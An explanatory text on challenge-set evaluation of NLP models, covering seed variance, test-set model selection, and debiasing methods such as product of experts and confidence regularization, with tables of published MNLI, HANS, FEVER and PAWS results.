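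That can't be the full explanation, though. In a second experiment, they edited the tables to contradict real-world facts. After inoculation on 100 of these items, ordinary accuracy fell to 69.7%, and this time accuracy on the original entailed and contradictory items also fell, from 72.0% to 66.1%.

### One hundred runs of the same model

All these comparisons use a score to describe a type of model trained on certain data, but the score comes from a single training run. Another run with the same type of model and the same data may give a very different score.

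In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained network and data, and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training items. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
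| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS overlap items, entailed | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS overlap items, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Of these, subject-object swaps | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Of these, passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 2019 score of 0% on swaps was therefore at the bottom of the range. The result on passives is much more reliable, since no run got more than 4% of them right.

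Suppose that a researcher trains an ordinary BERT once and it scores 20% on the non-entailed overlap items. A single run with a new training method scores 37%. If the method has no effect, both scores come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(12² + 12²) ≈ 17 points.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. Reporting the best of several runs is even worse, because the best of ten runs would typically score about 46%.

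With n runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 12 × √(2/n). A 10-point difference reaches twice that standard deviation at about 12 runs of each method. Larger differences need fewer runs. The 73% that Min and colleagues reached by adding swapped sentences is well above the best of the 100 ordinary runs, so it is unlikely to be luck.

### Why the scores vary so much

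In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of several kinds of model with ten random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run) and found that scores varied widely. On the numerical stress test, the best and worst runs of the same model could be 10 points apart.

They traced this to similarities between test items. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it does not. The variance of accuracy over N items then has two parts:

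Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs of items.

The Var(Cᵢ) part reflects how unstable individual answers are, and the Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) part reflects how often answers to different items change together. For BERT on HANS, the instability of individual answers alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure was 1.51. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.24.

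HANS items from the same template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, so a run tends to get them all right or all wrong. By these figures, the average over 30,000 HANS items is about as unstable as an average over 130 unrelated items. Generating more sentences from the same templates would not make the average more stable, and an error margin calculated from the number of items would be far too small.

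The variation also reflects real differences between the trained models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, studied image classifiers and separated real differences from the noise of a finite test set. On ordinary test images, runs that did unusually well on one half of the test set did almost no better than average on the other half. Real differences appeared when the test images came from a different distribution. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.257 percentage points on a set of sketches.

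Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found such differences inside the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the HANS overlap items and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. When both models came from the same group, accuracy on MNLI hardly fell. When the models came from different groups and the join was in the last quarter of the network, accuracy fell considerably. The runs had apparently learned similar features in their early layers but different ways of using them later.

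A high-scoring run may therefore have produced a better model, but it is poor evidence for the training method because the next run may not be as good.

### Choosing a model with the test set

Researchers usually decide when to stop training and which settings to keep by comparing candidate models on a development set, and they use the test set only once, at the end. Most challenge sets have no development set, because their creators published them as a single collection for testing.

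Choosing on the ordinary development set is honest but works badly. When Zhou and colleagues followed models through training, scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95. Correlations between these scores and challenge-set scores were mostly much lower. They then divided each challenge set, used 80% of it to choose among saved versions of BERT, and tested on the other 20%:

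| Test set | Chosen on MNLI | Chosen on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| Word overlap stress test | 59.9% | 66.0% |
| Numerical stress test | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9% | 81.0% |

The gains of up to seven points came from selection alone. If a paper chooses its model this way and compares it with a baseline chosen on MNLI, the new method will seem to help even if it does nothing. Choosing settings on the test items themselves gives a further advantage. Liu and colleagues similarly tried several learning rates in their inoculation experiments and reported the one with the best challenge score, so their figures for how much of a gap closes are somewhat favourable.

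The best-documented case comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The VQA-CP dataset is a challenge set designed to expose models that guess the answer from the question alone. It re-divides an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "yes" is the usual answer to "Is there a…" in training, "no" may be the usual answer in the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for almost all published methods, researchers chose their models using the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Many methods also relied, deliberately or not, on knowing how the test differed from the training data.

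To show how much this knowledge helps, they wrote a program that ignores the picture. It identifies the type of question from its first few words and picks an answer at random, giving higher probability to answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, compared with 73% and 31% for the best published methods they compared. It got almost no other questions right.

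They also trained a neural network with a penalty of the kind used in several published methods. The network sees each question a second time with a random picture, and the penalty lowers the score it gives to the correct answer there. This discourages answers based on the question alone, but a strong penalty also pushes the model away from answers that were common in training. The results, in percent, depend on the penalty's weight:

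| Penalty weight | Held-out training items | VQA-CP test, all questions | VQA-CP test, without yes/no and number questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7 | 38.8 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

A researcher who chose the weight by overall test accuracy would choose 12 and report a gain of nearly 17 points. Almost all of that gain comes from yes/no and number questions, where a model can score higher by reversing the training frequencies. On the remaining questions, a weight of 12 gains 0.2 points, and a weight of 5 does better.

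Researchers usually checked ordinary accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly balanced. That check showed a loss of under 3 points, but the model tested on the challenge set had lost more than 10 points on items like those it was trained on. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend setting aside 8,000 training items and testing the same trained model on both these and the challenge set.

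For text, it is safest to tune on one challenge set and run the final test on another. Splitting a single set at random is less safe when its items come from templates, because the same templates then appear in both parts. A researcher who does this should at least choose the baseline in the same way.

### What an average can hide

Reporting a challenge-set average next to ordinary accuracy shows failures on conflicting items, but it can still hide that a method has fixed some errors and caused others.

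On the edited INFOTABS hypotheses, for example, Gupta and colleagues measured a gain of 6.4 points after inoculation where the label had changed and a loss of 3.9 points where it had not. The model had become better at noticing edits that change the label but worse at ignoring other edits. An unweighted average of the two scores would show only a gain of 1.3 points.

Even a score for one heuristic and one label can combine very different results. Averaged over the 100 BERT runs, accuracy on the non-entailed constituent items was 13%. These are three of the five kinds of item behind that figure:

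| Premise and false hypothesis | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran" | 41% | 14–70% |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" → "The lawyer saw the banker" | 17% | 2–42% |
| "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" → "The doctors resigned" | 0% | 0–3% |

The two sentences with "unless" differ in which clause the hypothesis repeats. BERT often rejected the hypothesis when it repeated the clause after "unless", but almost never when it repeated the main clause, so the 13% average doesn't describe its accuracy on either type. A method could double the average by improving only on the type that BERT already got right some of the time.

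### What to report

A paper that uses a challenge set to support a claim about a model or a training method should give:

- **Both test sets.** Report ordinary and challenge accuracy for the same trained model, without retraining in between.
- **Scores per label and subcase.** Include the items on which the shortcut works, so that readers can see whether one kind of error has replaced another.
- **Several seeds with their spread.** Give the number of runs, the mean, the standard deviation and preferably the range. Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting separately how much of the variance comes from similar items changing together.
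- **The selection rule.** State which data determined the settings and the stopping point, and tune the baseline with the same data and as much effort.
- **A human baseline.** Use the same items and the same scoring, since people find some challenge sets harder than ordinary test sets, as they did with HANS.
- **A set that the method did not target.** Choose it before seeing the results, and do not use it for tuning.

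## Why do debiasing methods lower ordinary test accuracy?

A debiasing method changes how a model trains so that it relies less on a shortcut. The best-known methods reduce what the model learns from examples where the shortcut gives the right label. The ordinary test set contains many such examples, so accuracy there tends to fall. Utama and colleagues found that one method, product of experts, raised BERT's score on the HANS challenge set from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 82.8%. Their own method, confidence regularization, reached nearly the same HANS score with no loss on MNLI but did less well on other challenge sets.

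### The bias model

These methods begin with a bias model, a weak classifier that can use only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built one for word overlap in MNLI. It receives only five facts about the premise and hypothesis: whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, what share of them occur there, and two measures of how close the two sentences' words are in meaning. When the shortcut is in the wording of the hypotheses, the bias model is a classifier that receives only the hypothesis.

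For each training item, the bias model gives a probability bₖ to each label k. If y is the correct label, the item probably agrees with the shortcut when b_y is high and conflicts with it when b_y is low. The researcher has to know the shortcut in advance, though later methods don't require this.

A bias model can also use real evidence. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained three bias models on MNLI, where always giving the most frequent label scores 35.4%. The hypothesis-only model scored 52.5%, one with hand-made features for overlap, negation and length scored 65.4%, and one that used all the words in both sentences but ignored their order scored 66.1%. The words in two sentences are partly a shortcut and partly legitimate evidence about what the sentences mean, and a debiasing method will discourage the main model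 from using either.

### Reweighting

The simplest method multiplies each item's loss by 1 − b_y, so an item with b_y = 0.9 counts a tenth as much as usual. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with BERT, this raised the HANS score from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used the weight (1 − b_y)², so the same item counts a hundredth as much as usual.

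Reweighting needs a bias model that is wrong on some items. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial cue to MNLI, a token that nearly always ruled out one wrong label without revealing the right one. The bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every item, so all the weights were nearly equal. On test data where the token was random, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for product of experts.

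Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses a form of reweighting. It divides each item's loss by the bias model's highest probability, raised to the power 1.5. SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with the bias model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. But because the highest probability may belong to a wrong label, the formula also gives less weight to items on which the bias model is confidently wrong, which are the clearest counterexamples to the shortcut. The small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that debiasing has little effect on ordinary test accuracy.

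### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training. If pₖ is the main model's probability for label k, the combined probability is

p̂ₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ, or equivalently p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

The loss is −log p̂_y, and training changes only the main model. Since the bias model already uses the shortcut during training, the main model would reduce the loss only slightly by learning it too. For testing, the researcher discards the bias model and uses p alone.

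Clark and colleagues justify the product with an assumption: given the correct label, the shortcut features are independent of everything else in the item. Bayes' rule then gives

P(label | whole item) ∝ P(label | everything else) × P(label | shortcut) / P(label).

The last factor makes no difference when all labels are equally common. The bias model supplies P(label | shortcut), so training the product to fit the data should push the main model towards P(label | everything else).

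The cost becomes visible in the gradient, which determines how strongly an item changes the model. Let zₖ be the main model's score for label k before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is

∂(−log p_y)/∂z_y = p_y − 1.

For the product, log pₖ equals zₖ minus a term that is the same for every label. That term cancels when the product is normalized, so p̂ = softmax(z + log b) and the derivative is p̂_y − 1.

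Suppose there are three labels and the main model still gives each a probability of 1/3. The bias model gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. In ordinary training, the derivative has size 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Under product of experts, p̂ equals b because p is uniform, so the size is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. The item therefore has about 15% of its usual effect on the correct label's score.

The table gives the size of this derivative in several cases. The main model divides its remaining probability evenly between the two wrong labels.

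| Item | Main model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing (bias model gives the correct label 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| No cue (bias model gives each label 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting (bias model gives a wrong label 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Agreeing | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
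| Conflicting | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

At the start of training, both debiasing methods make a conflicting item count 9.5 times as much as an agreeing one. Later, once the main model assigns 80% probability to a conflicting item's correct label, reweighting has little left to change. But the product of the two models' predictions still assigns that label only 30%, because the bias model's wrong prediction outweighs the main model's correct one. Training therefore keeps pushing the main model further against the shortcut.

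Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the two extremes. If the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the item has no effect on training. If the bias model gives every label the same probability, the item counts as usual.

### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption can fail. Clark and colleagues tested this with an artificial cue that was useful on 80% of items and random on the rest, plus a second token that showed whether the cue was useful or random. On items with a random cue, a model trained with product of experts assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue pointed to, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. The model had learned to recognise these items and cancel the bias model's contribution in advance.

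Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model control how much the bias model counts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The model learns a positive number, g(x), for each item x. When g(x) = 1, the method is the same as product of experts, and when g(x) = 0, it is the same as ordinary training. On the artificial data, g(x) was close to 0 when the cue was random and about 1.9 when it was useful. On the test set with random cues, the model's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts.

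Training can also undo the debiasing by setting g(x) near 0 for every example. This happened on SQuAD, where g(x) averaged 0.13 and the score on Adversarial SQuAD did not improve. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b), which keeps the bias model's part of the product from becoming uniform. With the penalty, g(x) averaged 5.2. F1 rose from 42.5 to 51.8 on Adversarial SQuAD and fell from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary SQuAD. They acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength on the test sets, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

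### Where the accuracy goes

He and colleagues, whose method also uses a product of the two models, give two reasons for the loss. One is that the method no longer optimizes for accuracy on the training distribution, where the shortcut helps. Clark and colleagues measured how much a shortcut can help by adding artificial tokens to their data. An older neural model scored 86.5% when the token matched the correct label 80% of the time in both training and test data, and 78.9% when the tokens were random in both. A perfectly debiased model would have to give up those 7.6 points.

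The other reason is that the model has less to learn from, which Clark and colleagues also point out. He and colleagues had to train debiased BERT models for eight passes over the data instead of four because they learned slowly, as one would expect with such small gradients. In a more extreme version, they deleted every training item that the bias model got right. These are BERT's accuracies on MNLI, where ordinary training gave 84.5%:

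| Bias model | Product of experts | Deleting the items it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 65.5% |
| Hand-made features | 81.7% | 51.7% |
| All words, without their order | 82.1% | 54.9% |

Besides reducing the training data, deletion leaves only items that conflict with the bias model, so the reverse of the shortcut becomes a reliable cue. After deletion based on the hand-made features, BERT's results on HANS were close to those of a program that always answers "not entailed".

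The drop in accuracy also depends on what the main model can learn that the bias model can't. With the bias model that used all the words, BERT lost 2.4 points on MNLI, but the Decomposable Attention model, which, like the bias model, ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, found another cause, overconfidence in the bias model. If the product fits the training data perfectly, the main model's probabilities satisfy

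pₖ ∝ P(k | x) / bₖ.

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and A is correct for 70% of items like x. If the bias model gives A a probability of 0.8, the main model's probabilities are proportional to 0.7/0.8 = 0.88 for A and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for B, so the main model answers B and is wrong 70% of the time. If the bias model gave A 0.65 instead, the values would be 1.08 and 0.86, and the main model would answer A. With two labels, the main model chooses the less likely one exactly when the bias model overestimates the probability of the likelier one, and more training data would not prevent this.

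They then calibrated the bias models, adjusting their probabilities so that, for example, labels given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. With a bias model for word overlap, the better of two calibration techniques raised the accuracy of product of experts from 82.8% to 84.1% on MNLI, almost matching the 84.2% of ordinary training, and from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS. This technique can also change which label the bias model prefers, but a simpler one that can't change it still reached 83.9% on MNLI.

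Hypothesis-only bias models had been underconfident, and calibrating them lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain much of the accuracy loss in the overlap experiments. But a lack of training signal could still be a cause, because lowering b_y on agreeing items also makes their gradients larger.

Utama and colleagues found that when a model was trained with product of experts against word overlap, most of the lost MNLI accuracy was on items that the bias model could solve. Putting the bias model back into the product at test time restored MNLI accuracy to BERT's usual level but removed the gain on HANS. The main model had therefore come to depend on the bias model for part of the task, rather than losing language ability in general. Either it had never learned to solve those items alone, or it had learned to predict against the shortcut.

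### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues wanted the model to keep learning from agreeing items without becoming confident on them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, and record its probabilities t for every training item.
2. Flatten these probabilities according to the item's bias weight β, which is the bias model's probability for the correct label.
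3. Train a new BERT model to reproduce the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels.

The scaling formula is

S(t, β)ₖ = tₖ^(1−β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1−β).

With β = 0 the teacher's probabilities stay the same, and as β approaches 1 they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of labels. For example, if the teacher's output is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and β = 0.8, raising each probability to the power 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.588 and 0.496. Dividing these by their sum, 2.063, gives about (0.47, 0.28, 0.24). On a conflicting item with β = 0.1, the same output becomes about (0.87, 0.09, 0.04).

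The new model trains by minimising −Σₖ S(t, β)ₖ log pₖ. The method has no settings to tune.

Utama and colleagues attribute the method's better ordinary accuracy to the stronger incentive to learn from agreeing items. The size of the gradient alone does not support this explanation. With β = 0.9, the target for the correct label is 0.40, so a model that gives every label equal probability starts with a gradient of only 0.07, less than the 0.10 under product of experts.

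The training target is probably a more important difference. Raising the teacher's probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so a model that matches the resulting targets gives the teacher's answer on every item. Product of experts doesn't guarantee this. If the bias model gives the correct label 0.9, a main model that gives it 0.2 and the other two labels 0.4 each is wrong by itself, but the product of the two models still gives the correct label 0.82, so the loss is small.

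### The comparison on inference and fact verification

Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, using the same bias models and five training runs for each. They trained some models not to rely on word overlap and others not to rely on hypothesis-only cues, and tested each model only on the challenge set for that bias. The tables give percentages, with standard deviations where the paper reports them. The MNLI test scores come from the run with the median challenge score.

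These are the results for models trained against word overlap:

| Method | MNLI development | MNLI test | Other genres, development | Other genres, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 83.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 ± 0.3 | 83.3 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 83.0 | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 82.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 84.7 | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 83.4 |

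| Method | HANS, lexical overlap | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
| Product of experts | 72.9 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 73.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

Product of experts and confidence regularization both gain about 8 points on HANS (the figure in the paper's text is 7), but only product of experts loses accuracy on MNLI. Learned-mixin keeps nearly all its MNLI accuracy but gains less than half as much on HANS.

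The HANS averages combine entailed and non-entailed items. In the paper, an ordinary model scored 5.6% on the non-entailed subsequence items, compared with 36.0% for product of experts and 43.0% for confidence regularization. If those models were typical, the subsequence averages imply that accuracy on the entailed items fell from nearly 100% to about 95% with product of experts and 90% with confidence regularization. Both methods made the model answer "entailment" less often, but it was still wrong on more than half of the non-entailed items.

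Part of the gain comes simply from learning from a teacher's outputs. Training on the teacher's unscaled probabilities raised the HANS score to 64.4%, with 84.6% on MNLI. Using the scaled probabilities only as item weights gave 65.3% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. In the worked example above, these weights would be 0.47 and 0.87, much closer together than under 1 − b_y, which may be why this reweighting did not lower MNLI accuracy.

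Confidence regularization also made the model's confidence more accurate. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points on MNLI, compared with 7.7 for product of experts.

On MNLI-hard, confidence regularization gained only half as much as product of experts. These models trained against hypothesis-only cues:

| Method | MNLI-hard | MNLI-hard, other genres | MNLI development | MNLI test | Other genres, development | Other genres, test |
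|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8 | 75.9 | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 83.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 79.2 | 78.2 | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 80.4 |
| Product of experts | 79.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 84.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 78.3 | 77.3 | 84.6 ± 0.2 | 84.1 | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 84.2 |

Learned-mixin lost almost 4 points on the MNLI development set and gained only 2.4 on MNLI-hard. Utama and colleagues used the default strength for the method's entropy penalty because they had no development set for tuning it.

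For fact verification, they added a reweighting method by Schuster and colleagues that bases each item's weight on how strongly the word pairs in its claim predict the label. FEVER-Symmetric has two versions:

| Method | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
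| Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Reweighting by word pairs | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

Only confidence regularization improved ordinary accuracy, by 0.6 points. Reweighting by word pairs lost 0.3 points and scored best or tied for best on both challenge sets, so a simple method can also nearly avoid the trade-off.

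The FEVER development set is an imperfect test of ordinary accuracy. Xiong and colleagues note that its label proportions differ from those in the training data, so a method can gain or lose accuracy just by changing how often the model gives each answer. This might help explain why results for product of experts vary. The method lost 2.5 points in this comparison, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who trained the bias model and main model together, reported a rise from 86.0% to 86.5%. Their score on FEVER-Symmetric rose from 56.5% to 66.3%.

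### Paraphrases: less loss, but less gain

No method avoided the trade-off on paraphrases. The models were trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), and the challenge set was the Quora part of PAWS, in which most pairs share their words but are not duplicates. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for duplicates and non-duplicates, and the "mean" columns are unweighted averages of the two.

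| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | QQP mean | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | PAWS mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 90.5 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 53.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 84.7 | 69.7 ± 4.3 | 51.7 ± 4.3 | 60.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 87.2 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 60.5 |
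| Confidence regularization | 85.0 ± 0.7 | 91.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 | 91.0 ± 1.8 | 19.8 ± 1.3 | 55.4 |

Confidence regularization kept slightly more ordinary accuracy than product of experts, losing 2.2 points instead of 3.3 on the QQP mean. But it gained only 2 points on the PAWS mean, while product of experts gained 7. Utama and colleagues describe confidence regularization, their method, as finding a balance point beyond which accuracy on non-duplicates can rise only if accuracy on duplicates falls. This is fair, but the balance point is still close to the original model, which classified almost everything as a duplicate.

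Much of the change under product of experts is that the model answers "duplicate" less often. The ordinary model gave this answer for 97% of the PAWS duplicates and 90% of the non-duplicates. Product of experts lowered these rates to 71% and 50%, and confidence regularization lowered them to 91% and 80%. The gap between the two rates is widest for product of experts, at 21 points. Raising the probability required for an unchanged model to answer "duplicate" could also widen the gap, so these figures do not show how much better the model became at distinguishing duplicates from non-duplicates.

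Overall accuracy changes the comparison again. *DBR* (2025), which introduces a later debiasing method, lists 91.0% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS for BERT, and 86.6% and 56.8% for learned-mixin. These figures roughly match the separate scores above if 37% of the QQP pairs and 28% of the PAWS pairs are duplicates. With the same proportions, product of experts and confidence regularization would both score about 89% on QQP, but about 56% and 40% respectively on PAWS. A program that always answered "not a duplicate" would score 72% on PAWS, higher than BERT and all three of these debiasing methods.

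Utama and colleagues attribute the poor result to how common the shortcut is in QQP. The bias model correctly labels almost 80% of the training items from word overlap alone, compared with 50% for guessing. On 53% of them it gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Confidence regularization therefore makes most of the targets nearly uniform. For example, with β = 0.9, a teacher output of (0.97, 0.03) becomes about (0.59, 0.41). The labels are still in the right order, but a small error by the new model can reverse it.

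If this explanation is correct, adding training items on which the shortcut fails should help. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and tested on the remaining pairs, about 10,000. With all 2,500 pairs added, confidence regularization scored 77.1% overall, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training. Product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates but lost much of its accuracy on duplicates.

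### How large the loss is

In experiments with BERT on MNLI, the drop in accuracy from product of experts depends on the bias model. The table compares accuracy on the MNLI development set.

| Study | Shortcut in the bias model | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Word overlap | 84.2% | 83.0% | −1.3 |
| Utama and colleagues | Word overlap | 84.3% | 82.8% | −1.5 |
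| Xiong and colleagues | Word overlap | 84.2% | 82.8% | −1.4 |
| He and colleagues | Hypothesis only | 84.5% | 84.3% | −0.2 |
| Utama and colleagues | Hypothesis only | 84.3% | 83.5% | −0.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Hypothesis only | 84.2% | 83.2% | −1.0 |

The losses are small but consistent, and larger for word overlap, though there are exceptions. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that product of experts raised accuracy on MNLI from 83.9% to 84.4%, and on hard items from 76.4% to 78.4%. Clark and colleagues found another exception in a question-answering dataset from which they had removed all training questions about places. Product of experts raised the score on questions about places from 41.2% to 44.4%, and the ordinary score from 59.3% to 60.0%.

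Some of the loss may be unnecessary, because a model can solve an item without the shortcut even when the shortcut would give the correct label. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared an ordinary BERT model with bias models on MNLI and FEVER items that both got right. They removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. They counted an item as handled differently if different words mattered to the two models. Two annotators' judgments of 1,000 items agreed closely with this measure.

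On MNLI, the ordinary BERT model used different evidence from the hypothesis-only model on 32% of these items. In one item labelled as a contradiction, the hypothesis-only model relied on the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. A debiasing method would reduce the weight of this item even though BERT was already comparing the two sentences. Across the two datasets and two types of bias model, the share of items where the evidence differed ranged from about a third to nearly a half. It was lowest for contradictions, where BERT mostly relied on the same cues as the bias model.

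Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of all agreeing items wastes training data, and suggest considering an item's label when setting its weight. They did not train a model that left these items' weight unreduced, so their results do not show how much ordinary accuracy this would recover. They also caution that a model that relies on different evidence may be using a different shortcut.

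## Can the loss be avoided when the shortcut is unknown or the data are changed?

The debiasing methods of 2019 require a researcher to build a bias model by hand for a known shortcut. Later methods instead use a weakened version of the main model, on the assumption that a weak model learns shortcuts first. Such a model also solves many items without shortcuts, so discounting everything it can solve risks a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. Most of these methods lose one to four points on MNLI. Other researchers change the training data, but disagree about whether cleaning it can work.

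### A bias model trained on a small sample

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) built on their earlier work on confidence regularization. They first tested when BERT relies most on a shortcut by adding a digit to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses and making it match the correct label on 60% to 90% of those items. Early in training, BERT scored almost 100% on test items where the digit matched the label and almost 0% where it did not.

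They therefore trained a copy of BERT on a random sample of only 2,000 items for MNLI and 500 for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), and used this shallow model as the bias model. They chose the sample size and the number of passes so that the shallow model got 60% to 70% of the remaining training items right and was over 90% confident in most of its answers.

The shallow models scored 79% to 85% on MNLI items that a word-overlap classifier could solve and 56% to 59% on the others, which is still far above guessing. Some of their accuracy on the other items probably comes from real evidence about meaning. If so, debiasing also discounts items that the models solved using that evidence. Debiasing with product of experts gave an MNLI accuracy of 80.7% when it used the shallow model and 82.9% when it used a bias model for word overlap.

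To limit the loss, Utama and colleagues added annealing, which gradually flattens the shallow model's probabilities bₖ during training:

bₖ(t) = bₖ^α / Σⱼ bⱼ^α, with α = 1 − (1 − a)t/T.

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and a is the final value of α, which they set to 0.8. If the shallow model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, the 0.9 falls to 0.83 by the end of training. Under reweighting, the item's weight, 1 − b_y, rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

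Annealing raised the MNLI accuracy of product of experts from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered its HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. For reweighting, it raised both scores. Stronger annealing, set by a lower a, risks losing the gains on challenge sets. On QQP, the gains on PAWS shrank as a decreased and disappeared at a = 0, where training ends with all items weighted equally. BERT can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training as well.

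### A smaller model, or the main model's early layers

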